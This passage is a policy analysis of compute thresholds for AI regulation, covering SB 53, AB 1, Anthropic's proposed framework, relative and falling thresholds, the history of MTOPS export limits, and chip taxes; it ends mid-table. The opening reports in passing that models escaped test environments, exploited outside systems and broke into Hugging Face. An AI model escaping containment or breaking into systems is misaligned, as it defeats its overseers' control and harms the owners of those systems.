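The state's own review also focused on incidents and enforcement. Its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November 2026, after dozens of cases in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the report's main recommendations: baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting, and the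 power to order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to build its successors. The list does not include a new compute threshold.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP without changing the definitions of harm would have left the break-in, at best, a disputed case of deception. If the law had instead kept its threshold and defined incidents more broadly, the break-in would have been reportable if the models had used more than 10^26 FLOP. The definition of harm was therefore probably enough to exclude the break-in, and the compute threshold may also have excluded it.

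### Two proposals for 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 and described its threshold as a starting point. In June 2026 it proposed a lower threshold for federal law (Anthropic, 2026). The proposed framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would impose heavier duties than California's law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the government should be able to block or deter the release of a model that poses catastrophic risks, and that developers should have to submit their models to independent evaluation.

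The framework acknowledges that dangerous models may need less computation over time, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26. This is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, though a company of its size can also afford compliance more easily than a smaller rival can.

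California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it as a tougher SB 53 with real enforcement and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that it would cover more companies and more of the development process. Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The state would assign evaluators to work inside the largest companies. SB 27, introduced the same day, would go further by limiting the growth of capabilities.

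AB 1 would close both gaps that could have kept the Hugging Face break-in outside SB 53. Bauer-Kahan's office says the bill's broader definition of a critical safety incident would include the summer's losses of control. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill's lower compute threshold would cover models trained with as little as a tenth of the computation that SB 53 requires.

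The bill also replaces SB 53's revenue test for large developers with a spending test. Its strongest requirements apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The spending test covers well-funded laboratories that have nothing to sell yet, while SB 53 leaves these laboratories in its lighter tier.

| | Training compute | Company-size test for the strictest duties | Duties for smaller developers above the compute threshold |
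|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | more than 10^26 FLOP | revenue above $500 million | basic reports on models and incident reporting |
| Anthropic's framework | more than 10^25 FLOP | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion | none |
| AB 1 | more than 10^25 FLOP | frontier AI research spending above $100 million | some of the bill's requirements |

### Sacks's objection

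David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, has led the opposition to a 10^25 FLOP threshold. In October 2026, he attacked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written and that was circulating in Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that its provisions might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, he argued that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that compliance costs would weigh most on small firms and so favour large ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

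If leading runs use 10^27 FLOP, they do use a hundred times the compute of a run that just crosses 10^25. At the rate that Mertens and colleagues found, a hundred times the compute with equal methods would raise a score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning from 50 percent to about 83 percent. An average developer who just crosses 10^25 is therefore not building a frontier model, and Sacks is right that a law covering every such developer would reach well beyond the leaders.

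But the leaders don't all use 10^27 operations. If some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold. Companies differ so much in efficiency that the size of the largest run is a poor guide to how much compute a frontier model needs. A threshold close to 10^27 would limit the law to the biggest spenders and exclude some of the most capable models.

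The claim about small firms does not hold for the framework that Anthropic published in June. Under that framework, a start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has duties only if it also has $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $20 million to $40 million at current prices, so a wide range of developers could cross the compute threshold and remain exempt.

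But Sacks was criticising the draft bill, whose terms may differ from the framework's. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the draft puts the framework's ideas into legislative language but does not include everything the company would like to see in law (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The answer to Sacks holds only if the draft keeps the framework's company-size tests.

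The word "eventually" also strengthens the objection. If price-performance keeps improving at the nominal rate of 45 percent a year, then in three years a training run of 10^25 operations will cost about $6 million to $13 million. Almost any large technology company could then cross the compute threshold, and the revenue test would be almost the only limit on which companies the law covers. If legislators left the $500 million revenue figure unchanged, growth and inflation would also push more companies past it. The law would then cover many big companies with unremarkable models, but still not the typical start-up.

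Small firms have more reason to worry about AB 1, which appeared after Sacks made these remarks. A company that crosses the 10^25 threshold but spends less than $100 million a year on frontier research would be exempt from the state's embedded evaluators but would still have some duties. If those include the bill's risk assessments, they will cost more than filling in a page of basic facts. More companies will enter this group as computation gets cheaper. How serious the burden is will depend on how detailed an assessment California requires from a company with one mid-sized model.

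The spending test will weaken as price-performance improves. At current prices, $100 million buys between 2.5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. As that amount grows, a company that spends just under the limit could train steadily stronger models without ever having an embedded evaluator. SB 1047's cost limit had the same weakness, but a company under that limit would have escaped the bill completely, while under AB 1 it still has the basic duties.

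### How long a threshold of 10^25 would last

Much or all of the proposed tenfold cut, to 10^25 FLOP, would only make up for efficiency gains since Newsom signed SB 53. At gains of 3 to 10 times a year, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model of September 2025 fourteen months later with between 6.5 × 10^24 and 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the proposed threshold. The new threshold would still be too high to restore the original coverage of the October 2023 executive order. Even at the slower rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^26 FLOP model of October 2023 with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

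AB 1's threshold would also weaken before the bill took effect. SB 53 became law in September and came into force the next January. On the same timetable, AB 1 would apply from January 2028, and a change prompted by that month's yearly review could take effect in January 2029. The table shows how much computation a developer would need on each date to match a model that takes 10^25 FLOP when legislators first see the bill.

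| Date | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | Algorithms improve 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026, introduction | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| January 2028, entry into force | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| January 2029, earliest revision | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP |

A more practical test is how soon developers could match a 2026 frontier model without exceeding 10^25 FLOP. A Claude model below SB 53's threshold took at most 10^26 FLOP. If it took the full 10^26, matching it with a tenth of the computation would take 1 to 2.1 years at the same two rates. If it took only 3 × 10^25, the wait would be six months to a year. At the catch-up rate of 16 times a year, which applies once others have an example to copy, the waits would be about ten and five months. Under most of these assumptions, developers could stay below AB 1's threshold and still reproduce some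 of the abilities that prompted the bill before it came into force.

The threshold would probably cover the leading companies' best models for longer. A company that finds a better training method usually builds a better model with the same computation rather than the same model with less, so its largest runs are unlikely to fall below 10^25 soon, even if they stop growing. However, McCandlish remarked that some Claude models were well under 10^26, so their margin above the new threshold may be small. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, which would make the table's faster column more relevant.

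Efficient smaller developers already fall below the proposed threshold. AB 1 would not have covered DeepSeek-V3 or Magic's base model, and Anthropic's framework would also have set a minimum company size. A lower compute threshold could cover these models, but training runs of that size cost only a few million dollars, so it would also cover many ordinary developers. Exempting those developers by company size would also exempt a small company with an exceptional model.

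## Thresholds designed to move

SB 53's threshold can't change without a new law, and the European Commission has not used its power to amend the EU's. By contrast, American officials repeatedly raised the limits on computer exports between 1994 and 2006 to keep trade in ordinary computers free. Some researchers propose a relative threshold, defined by distance from the largest current training runs, which would rise as those runs grow, to keep the number of models a regulator has to supervise constant. Others want a cap on training compute that falls as algorithms improve, to keep the danger of the strongest model that anyone may train constant.

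### Export limits on powerful computers

The US government requires a licence to export powerful computers to certain countries, whose armed forces could use them to design weapons. In the 1990s it rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Like FLOP/s, MTOPS measures speed, not total computation. Chips kept getting faster, so a fixed limit that at first covered only supercomputers would soon have covered ordinary business machines.

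On 24 February 1994, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. The US government had negotiated the new figure with its partner country in a joint control regime and was already asking for 2,000. In January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences, while exports to tier 4 countries such as Iran and Libya were essentially banned. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel, and most of the later argument was about the limits for this tier.

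| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What the limit applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 1994 | 195 | definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (civilian), 2,000 (military) | buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 (civilian) | buyers in tier 3, after an earlier increase in July 1999 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | all buyers in tier 3 |
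| Fiscal year 2001 | 85,000 | all buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | all buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2006 | replaced by 0.75 weighted teraflops | all buyers in tier 3 |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed most of these changes. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase in the limit. That figure overstates the pace somewhat, because the first and last limits applied to different groups of countries. For civilian buyers in China and Russia, the limit rose 27-fold in the six years from January 1996. That is a factor of about 1.7 a year, still faster than the factor of about 1.4 a year under Moore's law.

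### Why the limits rose so fast

Officials justified the increases by arguing that they could no longer control the slower machines. For the 1996 revision, they relied on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already available worldwide, and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. According to the study, once a model had been on open sale for two years, its maker could no longer say where the older units had gone, and tracking them would cost more than government and industry were willing to pay.

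GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence in the study for this conclusion. Its own enquiries suggested that the tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The study was also supposed to assess what those countries could do with such machines, but its principal author said the government had not collected the necessary data. Officials raised the limits without analysing the threat. Export licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters had to judge for themselves whether a Russian or Chinese customer was civilian. After the change, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers.

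Congress responded by passing a law requiring the president to justify each later increase for the sensitive countries. The justification had to cover foreign availability, all potential military uses of the newly freed computers, and the effect on national security. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the president's report on the August 2000 increase discussed 22 military applications, although an earlier study for the government had identified 172 that ran on computers within the new limit. Officials set the new limit at 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected eight-processor computers with a speed of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001.

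They used the same reasoning for the increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, after a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. This time the reference machine was a server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. The president's report listed ten companies that were expected to be selling such servers by early 2002. When GAO asked the companies that May, only Unisys was making one, and a market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter. Demand in the countries concerned was also small. In 2001, exporters applied for only 16 licences for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the government approved 15.

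The limit had risen almost sevenfold in 17 months, only partly because chips got faster. Performance per processor rose about 1.8 times, from about 3,300 MTOPS in the eight-processor computer of 2000 to about 5,900 in the 32-processor server. The rest of the increase came from treating a 32-processor machine, rather than an eight-processor one, as ordinary. Officials could raise the limit faster than technology improved by choosing a larger reference machine.

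Defense Department officials told GAO that the figure of 190,000 was based on the market and the government's ability to control exports, not on the computers' military uses. Machines at or below that speed met 98 percent of the department's military computing needs. The State Department conceded some gaps in the justification but defended the decision, saying that foreign buyers could get the same power by linking cheaper computers into clusters.

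GAO had made a similar point in 2000, when clusters of off-the-shelf parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit for a single machine. But such clusters were hard to run, and an October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that they did not match a purpose-built computer. The higher limit therefore let some countries obtain a machine they had struggled to build.

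### How long the revisions took

Officials revised the limits at uneven intervals. Nearly two years passed between the 1994 and 1996 revisions, and three and a half years before the next. Then officials raised the limits three times in about thirteen months. Congress had added waiting periods, so the changes of August 2000 took full effect only in the next fiscal year, according to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a Commerce Department report. Exporters could use the 28,000 MTOPS licensing limit at once, but until February 2001 they had to notify the government of planned sales of computers above 12,500 MTOPS.

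Replacing the unit of measurement took much longer. MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how quickly it could fetch data from memory or exchange data with other processors. At a meeting in December 1997, government, industry and academic experts found that computers with the same rating could differ in real performance by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to grow. By 2000 officials and manufacturers agreed that the measure was out of date, but the Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that there was still no consensus on a replacement.

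The Commerce Department convened a panel of experts in 2004. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, accepted the panel's formula for calculating computer performance in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into effect in the United States in April 2006. The formula uses a new unit, the weighted teraflop, which counts trillions of floating-point operations per second and gives more weight to the specialised designs typical of supercomputers.

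The new limit used a better unit but was no better justified. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO reported that it could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 weighted teraflops over the alternatives, because nobody had documented the steps. Of the 29 computers the Commerce Department had licensed for export with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would have needed no licence under the new limit.

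This history suggests that officials can change the number in an AI threshold several times while the unit it is measured in becomes steadily less accurate. A FLOP count ignores algorithmic efficiency, much as MTOPS ignored memory and networking, and experts may agree that the unit is flawed years before they agree on a replacement.

### A limit tied to the best open model

Export controls achieve little if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. The Biden administration applied this reasoning to AI models in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. The rule restricted exports of advanced chips and of model weights, the parameters of a trained model. The threshold for weights was 10^26 operations. The rule did not restrict open-weight models, and it exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The effective limit was therefore 10^26 operations or the level of the best open-weight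 model, whichever was higher.

While open-weight models remained below 10^26 FLOP, that fixed threshold would have determined which models needed a licence. Once one passed it, the threshold would have risen automatically with each better open-weight release. The Bureau of Industry and Security could also have changed the number directly. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, so the automatic adjustment was never tested in practice.

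The limit would have depended on whichever company released the best open-weight model. A single release, possibly by a foreign developer, could have exempted every weaker closed model. That is reasonable for an export rule, since a foreign buyer could download the open model instead. It would be a poor basis for a safety rule, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when a similar one is freely available.

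The result would also have depended on how officials compared open models. An efficient one like DeepSeek-V3 could have moved the limit if they had ranked models by performance, but not if they had ranked them by compute.

### Relative thresholds

A relative threshold follows the largest training run instead. The idea predates AI regulation. In 2000, GAO collected proposals to replace MTOPS, one of which would have required licences for any computer fast enough to join the Top 500, a public list of the world's most powerful computers. Its supporters liked that the list used a published, testable benchmark and that one or two new chips could not suddenly change the limit. When officials consulted the list for the 2006 revision, GAO objected that its entries were self-reported. The Commerce Department replied that the organisers checked entries at random and that a manufacturer caught exaggerating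 would lose credibility with customers.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many AI models fixed and relative thresholds would cover. Using Epoch AI's database of notable models, they projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. For 2025 and 2026, they assigned 40 percent of it to training released models, and for 2027 and 2028, 30 percent. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went to models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth, size distribution and the largest model's share of the total.

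| Median forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The 90 percent intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The table exaggerates the contrast by comparing running totals for the fixed thresholds with yearly counts for the relative one, but the difference is still large when both are yearly. The medians imply roughly 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, up from 22 in 2025, while the relative threshold covers about 15 in both years.

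That steadiness follows almost directly from the method. If the largest model uses a share s of the year's training compute, and the models within a factor of ten of it use 90 percent of the total and average m times its size, their number is

N = 0.9 / (s × m)

Total compute cancels out, so its growth doesn't affect the answer. Kumar and Manning let s range from 5 to 50 percent, with a typical value of about 16 percent. If model sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, m is about 0.39 and N is about 15, in line with the forecast. If many companies were training models of similar size, so that the largest run used only 5 percent of the total, the same formula would give 46.

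The actual counts have been less steady than the medians. For 2020 through 2023, the database has 7, 19, 16 and 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest. All four counts fall inside the method's 90 percent intervals for those years, which Kumar and Manning count as considerable evidence for the forecast. This is a fairly easy test, though, because they built the method using data from the same years.

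Their forecast for 10^26 may already be too high. They expected 3 to 11 models above that size by the end of 2025 and 12 to 38 by the end of 2026, but CSIS found that Epoch AI was tracking only three in May 2026. Companies have become more secretive, which could explain part of the shortfall. Some leading developers may also have improved their models without the growth in training compute that the forecast assumes. McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Such forecasting errors do little harm to a relative threshold, because it rises only as far as the largest training run does.

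Efficient developers can fall below a threshold set as a fraction of the largest training runs. If leading runs use about 10^27 FLOP, as Sacks says, a threshold at a tenth of that would exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The biggest spender could also exempt its rivals from regulation by training one much larger model, even if that model were no better.

Kumar and Manning recognise that the choice depends on whether the risk comes from a model's position relative to the frontier or from the absolute amount of compute behind it. If the risk comes from the absolute amount, a relative threshold will eventually exempt dangerous models.

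### Caps that have to fall

For a ban on dangerous models, the threshold has to move the other way. Suppose governments decide that nobody may train a model with an effective compute above E*, measured with base-year methods. Since effective compute is A(t) × C, the cap on training compute must be

C = E* / A(t)

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the cap has to fall to a third of its value each year.

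The most detailed proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Under the proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities.

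Other proposals put the prohibition much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, but only four specify thresholds for training compute. Their absolute limits are 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27 FLOP. The highest is a thousand times the lowest, a difference equal to more than six years of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples each year, or three years if it grows tenfold. Because the proposals disagree so much about the starting level, it matters a great deal whether governments can correct it later.

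A cap that is too lenient might do permanent damage, whereas the authorities could correct one that is too strict by raising it. Barnett points out that a model which takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that the leading open-weight models take up only about a terabyte of storage. Once a dangerous model exists, no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. The authorities would then have to monitor far more machines, because they would need to track how people run models as well as how they train them. The cap therefore has to fall before developers can train a dangerous model beneath it.

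### When small clusters are enough

Inspectors can't visit every computer, so MIRI's draft would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 35 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. They would pass the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in three weeks but need nearly six years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24.

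Better algorithms reduce that margin of safety even if nobody buys a faster chip. If a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, 16 H100s could train one in a year once algorithms had become about 570 times as efficient. That would take 5.8 years if efficiency tripled each year and 2.8 years if it grew tenfold each year. To prevent it, governments would have to keep reducing the size of the clusters they leave unmonitored. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, an allowance of 16 chips would shrink to one in two and a half years. At the tenfold rate, it would take about 14 months. After that, inspectors would have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it wrong in any case.

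This is why their draft agreement would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or would help developers evade monitoring, while allowing work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend it for three reasons. First, steady progress would make the chip limits unworkable within a few years. Second, progress also comes in jumps that give little warning. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Third, an approach other than deep learning, the basis of today's AI, might need far less computation.

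Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That may be too pessimistic for a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP, which would prevent the efficiency gains that come with larger runs. Patel and Han measured efficiency gains of 1.9 times a year in small models. At that rate, the decline from 16 chips to one would stretch to more than four years, which is still a short time for an agreement meant to last for decades if necessary.

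Research limits are also harder to verify than chip limits. But Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research, few enough for inspectors to interview and intelligence agencies to follow. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research. If AI systems took over the research, as McCandlish expects them increasingly to do, tracking scientists would reveal much less.

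Developers could also combine many small clusters over the internet, which is called distributed training. The export controllers of 2000 had the same problem when buyers linked computers that were each below the limit. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and reducing their permitted size if that fails.

### How far apart the designs end up

The differences between these designs grow quickly. Every threshold in the table starts at 10^26 FLOP. The assumed growth rates are fourfold a year for the largest training runs and 2.8-fold a year for algorithmic efficiency.

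| Design | What it keeps constant | Threshold after three years | Effective compute just below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | the number in the law | 10^26 FLOP | 22 times the original |
| A tenth of the largest run | roughly, the number of covered models | 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 1,400 times the original |
| Falling cap | the capability of the strongest permitted model | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP | the original |

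The relative threshold and the falling cap started at the same level and both moved as their designers intended, but after three years the relative threshold is about 1,400 times as high as the cap. Like the relative threshold, the MTOPS limits rose with the market, regardless of what the machines could do. A threshold set in dollars also rises, but more slowly.

Requiring a threshold to keep up with technology doesn't specify whether it should rise or fall. A law with two purposes may need two thresholds. One could rise with the size of the largest training runs and determine who has to file detailed reports, while the other falls and sets the level above which training needs permission.

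### Formulas and discretion

The law can include a formula for raising or lowering the threshold, or the legislature can let an agency decide. The EU chose an agency, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU's law contains no automatic formula. Most treaty proposals also rely on discretion. MIRI's draft allows the parties to change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil under which member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds.

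The MTOPS limits show that officials can use their discretion quickly when somebody pushes for a change. Computer makers stood to gain sales from each increase, and they supplied the market forecasts that justified it. Nobody had a comparable commercial interest in keeping the limits down. The law required an assessment of military uses, but GAO found the justifications inadequate each time and the increases went ahead anyway. An agency in charge of a falling cap would face similar pressure against every reduction, because each year it would have to ban training runs that had been legal the year before. Lowering the cap would be harder still for a treaty body if every major power had to agree.

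A formula lowers the cap unless someone intervenes, so opponents have to make a successful case for intervening and can't block the change just by delaying a decision. A formula also lets developers plan. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing a relative threshold for three months at a time, based on the largest model that exists at the start of the period. A company would then know before training whether the rules applied. If an agency changes the threshold at its own discretion, the company has to guess, although the agency could reduce the uncertainty by announcing changes well in advance.

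Under a formula, lobbying continues but shifts to the choice of inputs. In 2000, Sandia National Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory, outlined an export limit indexed to sales. Every six months, or when industry petitioned, the Commerce Department would determine which American processors had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of their speed. Manufacturers would first have to show a minimum number of domestic sales, perhaps 100 or 500. Critics doubted that the sales data would be reliable or that the government could keep up with the market. One official objected that the index had nothing to do with national security.

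The official was right that the index had little to do with national security, but neither did the actual limits, and the index would at least have required evidence. In early 2002, nobody could have shown 100 sales of a 32-processor Itanium server, so a sales-based formula would have delayed the increase that officials granted based on a forecast.

A formula works best when its input is easy to observe. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers one of the simplest proposals, which would let companies use a model to automate AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The permitted capability would rise as more capable models reached that age, and auditors would need to know only when each model finished training and what it was doing. The size of the largest training run is harder to observe because companies keep such figures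 secret, but a regulator could require them to report it.

A falling cap depends on estimates of algorithmic efficiency, which is much harder to measure. If a treaty lowered its cap by a factor of 3 a year while algorithms improved tenfold a year, the effective compute it allowed would grow 11-fold in two years. If the treaty's research limits worked and algorithmic progress stopped, the same schedule would needlessly cut the effective compute it allowed to a ninth over the same period. An agency with discretion to adjust the cap can handle such surprises better, if it has good measurements and is willing to use them. Lifland and colleagues want the government to adjust some of their proposed limits in response to capability scores, but they warn that rules based on subjective judgements of risk are less robust to an incompetent or malicious government.

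A cap meant to prevent irreversible harm should probably fall on a schedule that an agency can speed up immediately but slow down only after publishing evidence that progress has slowed. Delay would then leave the cap too strict, which governments can correct later. An annual agency decision may be good enough for a reporting threshold, where a mistake mostly means too much paperwork or a few missing reports. But the agency needs the power to change the threshold on its own, which California's Department of Technology lacks.

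## Chip taxes set in dollars or as a percentage of price

A tax set as a percentage of price rises and falls with chip prices, so it doesn't need the revisions that a compute threshold does. But the tax per operation still falls as chips deliver more computation per dollar. The US government introduced two percentage levies on AI chips in 2025 and 2026. Both mainly concern chips bound for China, and neither aims to slow AI development in the United States. Applying similar rates to every developer would probably delay AI development by weeks or months.

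### Two levies on chips bound for China

In April 2025, the Trump administration banned the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip and a comparable AMD chip to China. It reversed the ban in July but held back the export licences. According to the Tax Policy Center, a research group, Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump agreed on 6 August that the company would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. The Commerce Department approved the licences two days later, and AMD accepted the same terms.

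Trump wanted money in return for approving the sales, and told reporters that he had first asked for 20 percent. One Wall Street research firm expected the payments to total about $2 billion, which implies sales of roughly $13 billion. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why neither the companies nor the administration called the payment a tax.

In January 2026, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), justifies it on national security grounds. The United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs, and the tariff's stated purpose is to encourage more domestic production.

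The tariff covers very few chips. It applies only within two narrow ranges of speed and memory bandwidth. The speed ranges correspond to about 0.88 to 1.09 × 10^15 FLOP/s and 1.30 to 1.32 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit format. A chip with twice the speed would fall outside both ranges, so the tariff would not apply to it. Even chips within the ranges are exempt if imported for US data centres, repairs, research, public services, start-ups, or consumer or civil industrial products. To count as a data centre, a facility must need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A tax meant to slow frontier development would fall first on these large data centres, which this tariff exempts.

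*President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, concludes that the tariff is aimed at Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips bound for China. A licensing rule introduced at the same time requires an independent third party in the United States to test these chips before export. The chips are made abroad, so they must enter the country for testing, and they incur the tariff when they do. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the tariff proclamation rules out such refunds. Trump had already said that China could have the chips only if the US government received 25 percent of the sales.

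Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* says the tariff appears to be a way around the constitutional ban on export taxes. It adds that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the H200, might avoid the tariff even on chips bound for China. A deal with Taiwan lets companies building chip factories in the United States import 2.5 times their planned American capacity duty-free during construction.

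The two levies apply to sales that the government could have banned. Chinese developers pay more for American chips than they would under unrestricted trade, but they progress faster than they would under a ban like that of April 2025, because even expensive chips are much more useful to them than none.

### Wider taxes under discussion

The January proclamation described the tariff as the first phase of a plan, with a second phase that would tax a much wider range of chips but give better terms to companies that invest in American production. Trump also asked for an update on data-centre chips by 1 July 2026 so he could decide whether to change the tariff. The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* calls the data-centre exemption the expensive one and reports that it is under review.

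Politico reported in late August that officials were considering tariffs on laptops, games consoles and data-centre servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. Commerce officials had indicated privately that existing exemptions might not carry over. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration was still working on the policy and that companies producing in the United States would not pay (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026).

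A tariff without the data-centre exemption would be much closer to a tax on American AI development, because TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips abroad. An excise taxes a product wherever it is made, but companies could avoid the tariff by buying American-made chips, so its effect on the pace of AI would fade as domestic factories opened.

The main proposals in Congress would tax data centres and AI use rather than the chips themselves. A white paper from Senator Ron Wyden's staff on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) proposes an excise tax on data centres. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes it as a tax on the operators' gross receipts, which would make it a percentage tax. Wyden and Senator Mark Warner would also stop data-centre companies from immediately deducting the full cost of new equipment from their taxable income. A bill from Representative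 Andrea Salinas would charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and another bill would tax the use of AI models.

None of these is a tax on chips themselves. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a computer equipment tax and a chip tariff or export fee among its options for legislators, but does not recommend any one approach.

### A $5,000 tax and a 25 percent tax on two chips

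Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020 and its successor, the H100, in 2022. Prices vary between buyers, so the example below assumes round prices of $15,000 for the A100 and $30,000 for the H100. The H100 price is based on a cluster of 16 that cost $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 per chip. The A100 price is a rougher guess.

With P for a chip's price, v for its speed, T for a specific tax in dollars and t for an ad valorem rate, the two taxes per unit of speed are

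specific tax = T / v

ad valorem tax = t × P / v

The table applies both taxes to each chip. Its last two rows assume that algorithmic efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year between the two launches, or about 7.8-fold in two years.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price before tax | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Peak 16-bit speed, in trillion FLOP/s | 312 | about 1,000 |
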